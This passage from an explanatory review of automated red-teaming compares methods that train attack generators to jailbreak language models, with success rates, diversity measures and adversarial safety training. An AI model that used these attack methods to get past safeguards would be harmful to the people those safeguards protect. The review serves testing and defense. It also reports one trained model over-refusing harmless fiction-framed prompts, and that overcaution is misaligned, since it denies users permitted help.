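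Strong deduplication also lowered the number of categories in which more than 10% of prompts succeeded, from 13 of the 14 to 12.

Fine-tuning on uniform data raised success from 21.1% to 56.2% but reduced the number of topics from 196.1 to 181.9. Fine-tuning by itself therefore did not move the whole front, and a tester who cared mainly about diversity might still have preferred the untuned generator. The strongly deduplicated generator had both a higher success rate and more topics than every untuned version.

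Deduplication probably helps because it limits how often the training data repeat the most common successful approach, so the generator learns from a wider range of successes. But it needs more successes to begin with. The strong version started with 5,000 per category and kept 2,000, and the success rates in the table don't account for the effort of finding them.

Fine-tuned generators kept their advantage when the target changed. Hu and colleagues trained the target to refuse the prompts they had found, fine-tuned the generator again on the new target, and repeated the cycle. After two rounds, a fine-tuned generator's success rate had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%, and its coverage from 321.0 topics to 306.3. In a separate series without generator fine-tuning, the success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, and coverage from 196.1 topics to 165.3.

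### Adding fidelity to real users

The generator in that test had learned a third goal, *fidelity*, which is how closely its prompts resemble those of real users. Hu and colleagues measured it with *perplexity*, a score that is low when a language model finds a text predictable. They trained GPT-2 on real user prompts and computed

fidelity = (perplexity of real prompts) / (perplexity of generated prompts),

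averaged over the categories. If real prompts had a perplexity of 30 and generated ones 60, fidelity would be 0.5. To improve it, the researchers added training pairs in which both prompts had succeeded but the preferred one had lower perplexity.

| Generator | Success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Uniform, 500 fidelity pairs per category | 53.5% | 173.6 | 0.520 |
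| Uniform, 1,000 fidelity pairs per category | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Strongly deduplicated | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Strongly deduplicated, 1,000 fidelity pairs per category | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

If a tester compares only success and topics, the strongly deduplicated generator dominates the one in the last row, which the tester would discard. When fidelity is included, neither dominates the other. The strongly deduplicated generator also no longer dominates the untuned one, whose prompts are more realistic. The generator in the last row is the only fine-tuned one that beats every untuned version on all three goals.

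Adding a goal usually leaves more methods on the front, as Li and Yao observe in optimisation generally. All six fine-tuned generators that Hu and colleagues tested are undominated on the three goals, so the front no longer narrows the choice. A tester can narrow it by replacing one goal with a minimum requirement. If fidelity must be at least 0.5, three generators remain, and one of them dominates another on the other two goals. The tester then chooses between a generator with 53.5% success and 173.6 topics and one with 48.4% success and 321.0 topics.

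Perplexity is a rough measure of realism. Bland or repetitive text is easy to predict, so a generator can raise its fidelity score by producing duller text. The shopping-assistant study by Lu and colleagues also used people's ratings and real shoppers' questions, which are slower to use but harder to score well on with dull text.

### Hypervolume

To summarize a whole front in a single number, researchers often use *hypervolume*. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines it as the size of the region that the front dominates, bounded by a *reference point* that is worse than the results on every goal. With two goals, each method adds the rectangle between its point and the reference point, and overlapping areas count once.

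Take the three generators from the first table and a reference point of 50% success and 150 topics. The strongly deduplicated generator has 2.5 points more success than the reference and 196.4 more topics. The moderately deduplicated one extends the region by 2.4 points at a height of 66.1 topics, and the uniform one by another 1.3 points at a height of 31.9:

2.5 × 196.4 + 2.4 × 66.1 + 1.3 × 31.9 = 691.

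Without the middle generator, the total would be 82 lower. Hypervolume therefore gives credit for a point that no weighted sum would select.

If one front is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere, its hypervolume is always larger, provided that the reference point is worse than all the results. Changing units, for example from percentages to fractions, doesn't affect the ranking. But when each front is better in a different place, the ranking can depend on the reference point. In an example by Li and Yao, one set has a hypervolume of 44 and another has 40, but moving the reference point changes these to 48 and 49.

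The measurements from *Jailbreak-Zero* can produce a larger reversal when the uniform generator alone is compared with the two untuned versions, one plain and one asked for unseen topics. With a reference point of zero success and zero topics, the uniform generator has the larger area, 10,223 to 4,614. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) uses a common rule that places the reference point a tenth of the range below the lowest value on the front. Here that point is 12.3% success and 177.6 topics, and the untuned generator has the larger area, 279 to 190. The untuned generator succeeds less than half as often, but the first 177 topics no longer count, which removes nearly all of the uniform generator's area.

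It makes more sense to set the reference point at the lowest success and diversity that would still be useful, and to check whether the ranking of methods holds for other reasonable choices. The methods should also have the same number of settings, because each setting adds a point, and an extra point can raise hypervolume but never lower it.

### ToxiPrompt

Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, tried to move the front by training the generator in two stages. The first stage rewards prompts that differ from others in the same batch in meaning and wording, then paraphrases the prompts and keeps the most novel versions. This stage does not depend on whether the prompts elicit toxic replies. The second stage rewards a blend of novelty and toxic replies, with a KL penalty that weakens over time. Both the generator and the target were Llama 3.2 1B.

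The researchers compared ToxiPrompt with the curiosity method, the flow network, CALM, and a method that improves prompts by following gradients. An automatic scorer rated the target's replies, and a prompt's toxicity was the highest rating among several replies. Higher numbers are better in every column:

| Method | 1 − Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 0.534 | 0.341 | 0.158 |
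| Gradient-based | 0.597 | 0.650 | 0.467 |
| CALM | 0.768 | 0.444 | 0.610 |
| Flow network | 0.567 | 0.405 | 0.568 |
| ToxiPrompt | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.651 |

ToxiPrompt dominates the other four methods whichever measure of diversity is used. Its lead over CALM in toxicity is small, but it grew when Lee and Lee sent the prompts to models from other families. ToxiPrompt's toxicity was 60% higher than CALM's on Qwen3 4B and 71% higher on Mistral 7B.

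The diversity figures somewhat favour ToxiPrompt because its first stage rewards low Self-BLEU, and the researchers used both Self-BLEU and distinct-2 to choose which version of the generator to keep. Both measures compare only wording. At test time, ToxiPrompt's published procedure also generates several candidates and keeps the most toxic one that is novel enough, which gives it an advantage unless the other methods get as many tries. The comparison includes only one point per method, so it doesn't show how the other methods would have performed at other settings.

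Lee and Lee chose a version using the harmonic mean of diversity and toxicity, 2DT/(D + T), which is low whenever either score is low. This method can select some points that could not be selected with a weighted sum. Suppose one generator scores 0.9 on diversity and 0.1 on toxicity, a second scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.45 on both. At least one of the first two has a weighted average of 0.5 or more under any weights, so the third never ranks first. It does rank first by harmonic mean, with 0.45 against 0.18 for each of the others.

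### Selecting a test set with a weighted sum

Weighted sums can also select individual examples for a test. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, generated a large pool of questions about safety, privacy, factual accuracy and needless refusals, and selected a subset by maximising a weighted sum of four goals:

- *difficulty*, the share of models that fail on the question
- *separability*, p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that succeed
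- *diversity*, the smallest embedding distance between any two selected questions
- *novelty*, the average distance to the nearest question in an existing test

Separability measures how well a question distinguishes between models. It is zero if all models fail or all succeed, and highest, at 0.25, if half of them do. Deniz and colleagues gave it the largest weight, 5, but despite this weight it can add at most 1.25 to the score. If difficulty had a weight of 1, their sum would be highest for questions that 60% of models fail, rather than those that all of them fail.

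Finding the best subset exactly would take too long, so the program adds one question at a time, always choosing the highest-scoring one that is far enough from those already selected. This minimum distance separately enforces diversity by excluding near-copies of selected questions, however difficult they are.

To check the weights, the researchers selected other subsets of the same size and tested them on models that had not influenced the selection. They scored each subset by the harmonic mean of how consistently it ranked the models across three runs and how many pairs of models it separated by more than one percentage point.

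| Selection | Safety questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.896 | 0.835 |
| Difficulty only | 0.947 | 0.861 |
| Equal weights | 0.927 | 0.863 |
| Published weights | 0.954 | 0.863 |

Difficulty alone did almost as well as the full sum. The gap on safety was 0.007, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.009 among random subsets. The other goals therefore added little to the test's ability to rank models. Diversity might still have helped the test reveal more kinds of failure, but this score doesn't measure that.

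### How a front can mislead

A plot with only one point per method may reflect the chosen settings more than the methods. *OpenRT* (2026) tested many attack methods in a shared framework. One method, Mousetrap, succeeded on 97.5% of test goals against GPT-5.2 with a diversity score of 0.174, while TreeAttack, a high-diversity method, succeeded on 11.0%. Rainbow Teaming scored below 0.001 on diversity because its prompts for different requests were virtually identical. Samvelyan and colleagues designed that method to produce variety, so the score probably reflects how the framework ran it more than the method itself. Similarly, Padmakumar and colleagues found that the same diversity term reduced success only slightly in one training setup but ruined training in another.

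Giving methods different numbers of attempts can greatly change where they fall on the plot. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2, a model from 2023, in which one method succeeded on 89% of goals and its rival on 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second on a single reply. In a separate test, they sent Llama 2 each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times and succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The plot should therefore include simple repetition as one of its points.

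The number of messages per attack also affects the comparison. In *FERRET* (2026), a method called FLIRT wrote the most varied attacks but succeeded less often than the paper's new generator, so neither dominated the other. FLIRT sends one message per attack, while the new generator normally holds a conversation. When the researchers limited both to one message, with Llama Maverick as the target, the new generator was ahead on both goals, with 13.7% success and a diversity of 0.275, against 12.8% and 0.266 for FLIRT. Those margins are small enough to be chance, but FLIRT no longer led in diversity.

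Using the same judge for every method is necessary but may not be enough. If a is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

(share of real failures it detects) × a + (share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags) × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both truly fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. For the first target, the judge detects 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of acceptable replies, so it reports a 60% failure rate. For the second, it detects 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so it reports 46%. The same thing can happen with two generators if one draws stranger replies, so testers should measure the judge's errors separately for each method. The choice of judge can also change a ranking. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on identical replies, and in one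 comparison the judge and cutoff determined which model looked more robust.

Unequal numbers of successes also distort topic counts, which grow with sample size. If a generator covers 400 equally common topics, 1,000 successes will include about 367 of them and 300 successes only about 211. Hu and colleagues counted topics among 1,000 successes in the categories that had enough, and among all the successes in the others. The untuned generator succeeded with less than 10% of its prompts in five of the 14 categories, so some of its counts may come from smaller samples. Asking for unseen topics reduced the number of successes further, so the 15% gain in topics may be an underestimate.

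A method's place on the front can depend on how diversity is measured. In the ToxiPrompt comparison, CALM dominates the gradient-based method when the measure is 1 − Self-BLEU. With distinct-2, the gradient-based method is more diverse, and neither dominates. CALM also has the higher harmonic mean with 1 − Self-BLEU (0.68 to 0.52) but the lower one with distinct-2 (0.51 to 0.54).

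## Choosing between harder and more varied examples

The right point on a Pareto front between difficulty and diversity depends on what the examples are for. Four common purposes are estimating worst-case risk, finding unknown weaknesses, training a more robust model and ranking models.

### Estimating worst-case risk

A developer who wants to estimate worst-case risk needs the hardest examples available, because weaker ones can understate it. In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues described AdvGRPO, a method for training generators with GRPO. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters made GPT-4.1 fail on 23% of test goals with a single message. After training, it succeeded on 79%, and a version that could send up to five messages succeeded on 90%. A tester who used only the untrained generator would have measured a failure rate less than a third as high as either trained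 version produced.

Diversity matters here even though an attacker needs only one attack that works, because a narrow generator can miss goals that a different approach would reach. Suppose one generator succeeds on 80 of 100 goals and another on only 50, but 12 of those 50 are goals that the first generator missed. Together, they show that an attacker can reach at least 92 goals.

Pooling attacks from several generators is often a better way to get this variety than making one strong generator more varied but less successful. *SEMA* (2026), which trains generators to write several messages in advance, reports that each trained generator settles into a fairly narrow style but that separate training runs produce noticeably different strategies. Attacks pooled from 14 of these generators had a mean embedding distance of 0.38, compared with 0.288 and 0.466 for two other methods. The 14 generators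 also differed in their starting models, training targets and number of messages, so the figure doesn't show how much variety comes from repeating a run alone.

Variety matters more after the developer has fixed the target model, because a new search can still find attacks that work, as one did after the safety training in Rainbow Teaming.

### Finding unknown weaknesses

A tester looking for unknown weaknesses cares about the number of causes, not the number of failures. In this invented example, the tester has three sets of 200 requests to the navigation assistant, and the developers can repair a cause once they have seen five failures from it:

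| Cause of failure | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler word before the rating | 160 | 20 | 2 |
| Closed car park | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Price limit ignored | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Driver's correction ignored | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong branch of a chain | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Holiday opening hours | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total failures** | **160** | **60** | **12** |
| **Causes repaired** | **1** | **5** | **0** |

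A causes far more failures than B, with an attack success rate of 80% against 30%, but developers repair five causes with B and only one with A. C spreads its failures most evenly but produces too few for the developers to repair anything. Developers need examples varied enough to reveal different causes and hard enough to produce the failures needed to diagnose them.

The result also depends on how many examples a repair takes. If the developers needed 50 failures per cause, perhaps because they had to retrain the assistant, A would lead to one repair and B to none. The tester could then use B to discover the causes and a seeded generator to write more examples of each.

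In practice, nobody knows all the causes in advance. Program testing avoids this problem because researchers can insert the faults themselves. In *FAULTLENS*, Liu, Lyu and Zhang (2026) made 1,960 faulty changes to 20 short, automatically generated programs that choose which database indexes to activate as the workload changes. These faults came from 13 families, such as shifted schedules and damaged thresholds. The full suite had 1,620 or 2,700 tests, depending on the workload, and the researchers aimed to find most of the faults with far fewer.

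They compared two main ways of ordering the tests. The failure-driven order picks the test that detects the most faults in earlier programs, sets those faults aside, and repeats. The mixed order alternates between these tests and tests chosen without any information about faults, to cover as many kinds of input and periods of time as possible. On new programs with familiar kinds of fault, the shares of faults detected were:

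| Tests run | Failure-driven | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 76.9% |
| 16 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 89.2% |
| 32 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

Adding diversity lowered coverage by almost 9 percentage points with four tests and raised it by less than one with 32. The researchers then withheld a whole family of faults while ordering the tests and measured how many faults of that family the tests detected in new programs. With 32 tests, average coverage was 84.6% for the failure-driven order and 94.9% for the mixed one. A tester who trusts the list of past faults and can run only a few tests should therefore favour the failure-driven order, while one who expects new kinds of fault should reserve some tests for variety.

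The mixed order still missed nearly a third of the shifted schedules when that family was withheld. Random selection is a demanding baseline here because it ignores past faults, so withholding a family cannot hurt it. Random selection's 95.6% in the table is not directly comparable with the 94.9%, which gives small fault families as much weight as large ones. Liu and colleagues counted only faults that some test in the full suite could detect, and reordering the tests cannot reveal any others.

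### Training a more robust model

Easy attacks are of little use in safety training, because the target already refuses them. AdvGRPO addresses this by training the generator alone at first and then alternating between generator and target every ten steps. A language model rates each reply from 0 to 10 on how closely it addresses the harmful request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The generator's main reward is

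A = a × (c + d)/200.

The target receives 1 − A on harmful requests and a score for relevance and detail on harmless ones. Harmless requests make up half of its training, so it cannot do well by refusing everything.

The generator needs a head start because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. When Bullwinkel and colleagues skipped the first stage, which provides this head start, the target's failure rate rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 21.8% to 32.1% on the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak. These are averages of three runs, and the second increase is uncertain because the runs varied widely. A larger generator also produced a more robust target than a smaller one did.

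But the successful generators became narrow. They nearly always used the same kind of framing and changed only the wording. The researchers tried two remedies that act on *token entropy*, a measure of how evenly the generator spreads its probability over the next token. One was a bonus for higher entropy in the first five tokens, where the strategy usually takes shape. The other, called OPEFO, rescales the training updates so that increases and decreases in entropy cancel out. They tested three generators, trained identically apart from the remedy, against GPT-4.1:

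| Remedy | Attack success | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The bonus lowered success by about 10 points and increased diversity only slightly, while OPEFO changed almost nothing. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that even the bonus had mainly changed the surface framing. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead.

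They also compared their target with targets from two other methods that train both sides. All started from the same Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts on which each target failed:

| Training | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 23.7% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 22.0% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
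| AdvGame | 4.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGRPO | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |

The AdvGRPO target still failed on nearly a quarter of the prompts in DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of attacks used in training may explain this, but they did not test the explanation by training a target against a more varied generator and comparing the results. Tava reproduced the narrowing but did not test the trained targets on unfamiliar attacks.

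Results from the other methods don't settle whether harder or more varied examples are better. AdvGame did much better on DAN, but it also uses a different training algorithm. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which introduced Self-RedTeam, reports that its trained generators wrote more varied attacks than the original model. Yet the Self-RedTeam target did worse than the AdvGRPO target on all four tests, so a more varied generator is not enough by itself.

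### Changing only the training attacks

A better test keeps the training procedure fixed and changes only the attacks. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B this way. One copy was trained on attacks from a generator that had learned to attack through reinforcement learning, without being given any example attacks. The other was trained on attacks from PAIR, a prompt-rewriting method.

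The researchers then attacked both copies with five methods, including PAIR, and scored each reply for how specific and convincing its harmful content was. The average score fell by 43.2% for the first copy and 28.6% for the second. The second copy improved sharply against PAIR but much less against methods unlike PAIR. These results show that the source of the attacks matters. They don't show that diversity is the reason, because the researchers did not measure how varied either set was. The sets may also have differed in difficulty or in how closely they resembled the test attacks.

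The first copy also became too cautious. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of 250 harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to the target responding to the framing of requests instead of their intent. The harmless examples in its training were ordinary requests, so adding harmless requests with the same framings as the attacks might have helped.

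In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of diversity by making three training sets from the same harmful instructions. Two sets each used a single method to disguise the instructions, and the third used six. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on safe replies to each set. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the share of extremely harmful replies fell from 37% before training to 24% and 20% with the single-method sets, and to 10% with the six-method set.

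Part of that advantage comes from familiarity, since the largest gap was on a benchmark that used one of the mixture's six methods, and neither of the other sets contained that method. On DAN and JailbreakV, two outside collections of jailbreaks, the mixture beat the better single method by only 6 and 5 points. The mixture may also have been harder, because its disguised instructions had all worked on the target, and Wu and colleagues describe no such filter for the other two sets. The experiment supports training on varied attacks, but the benefit on unfamiliar attacks is probably smaller than the overall average suggests.

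A target can also learn to resist tactics it has never seen. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a model to work out the intent behind a disguised request. When trained without three of the tactics, which made up about a fifth of the training examples that used tactics, the model still resisted those three better than models from two rival methods did. This suggests that a training set need not contain every tactic if the target learns what the tactics have in common. It does not show that narrow training is enough, because the remaining examples were still varied.

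Lee and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues had likewise trained more robust targets with varied attacks, though their sets also came from different generators.

### When more variety trains a worse model

The clearest contrary result comes from mathematics. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new problems based on 7,500 existing ones, then trained Gemma 2 9B, another 2024 model, on the new problems. They measured difficulty by how often the model failed in 16 attempts, and discarded problems it solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. They measured diversity by the number of different skill combinations, such as algebra with factoring.

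The simplest method altered the original problems at random, while the most elaborate one kept the hardest problems for each skill combination in an archive and altered those. The archive method's training set covered about 3,000 skill combinations, compared with 2,000 for the simple method. But the model trained on it solved only 44% of the problems in a standard test, while the model trained on the simple method's problems solved 47%. Without any new problems, the model solved 38%. The simple method also led to better results on AIME, a harder competition whose problems differ more from the originals.

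Havrilla and colleagues suggest two reasons. The archive method produced fewer usable problems from the same number of attempts. It may also have collected more invalid ones, because a problem whose intended answer is wrong looks difficult when the model's correct answers are marked wrong. The method can store such a problem as one of its hardest and then generate more like it.

The researchers drew equally large training sets from a single pool of problems to separate diversity from these side effects. With about 33,000 problems, a model trained on a set chosen for diversity solved 25% of AIME problems within 96 attempts, compared with 19% for a model trained on a random set. On the standard test, which resembled the original problems, choosing for difficulty helped more than choosing for diversity. Choosing for both worked best on both tests at nearly every training-set size.

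Diversity is therefore useful when it adds what the current examples lack and the model will face later. New skill combinations add little if the test mostly uses familiar ones. For the navigation assistant, requests for 50 new cuisines would raise topic diversity but do little to help drivers who correct an earlier request. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect with categories of harm. A model trained on only two of 14 categories was slightly safer in those two than one trained on all 14, but less safe in the others.

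A developer choosing training examples should first remove invalid ones, then select from the rest for both difficulty and relevant variety. To find out whether more variety helps, the developer can train two models on sets of equal size, one set more varied than the other, and test both models on a kind of failure that neither set contains.

### Ranking models

To rank models, a tester needs examples with high separability, meaning that some models fail them and others pass. If the examples are too easy, the differences between models may be too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose two models fail on 1% and 2% of 500 examples. The 95% margin on the difference is about 1.5 points, which is larger than the 1-point difference itself, so the ranking is uncertain. On harder examples, the same models might fail 30% and 45% of the time. The margin would then be about 6 points on a 15-point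 difference, leaving little doubt about the ranking.

Too little diversity can produce a clear ranking that is wrong for most uses. Suppose model A fails on 60% of requests with a filler word and 5% of all others, while model B fails on 10% and 20%:

| Share of test requests with a filler word | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.5% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 19.0% |

A generator that has come to produce only examples with filler words would make B look five times as reliable as A, even if A is better for most drivers. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the gaps between three models depended on the type of attack, and that two of the models swapped ranks when fewer judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded.

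To rank models, the tester should set the share of each kind of request according to how people will use the models, then choose moderately difficult examples within each kind. The resulting test will often be neither the hardest nor the most varied available. Every model should face the same examples, and these should not all come from a generator trained against one of the models, since they would be unusually hard for that model.
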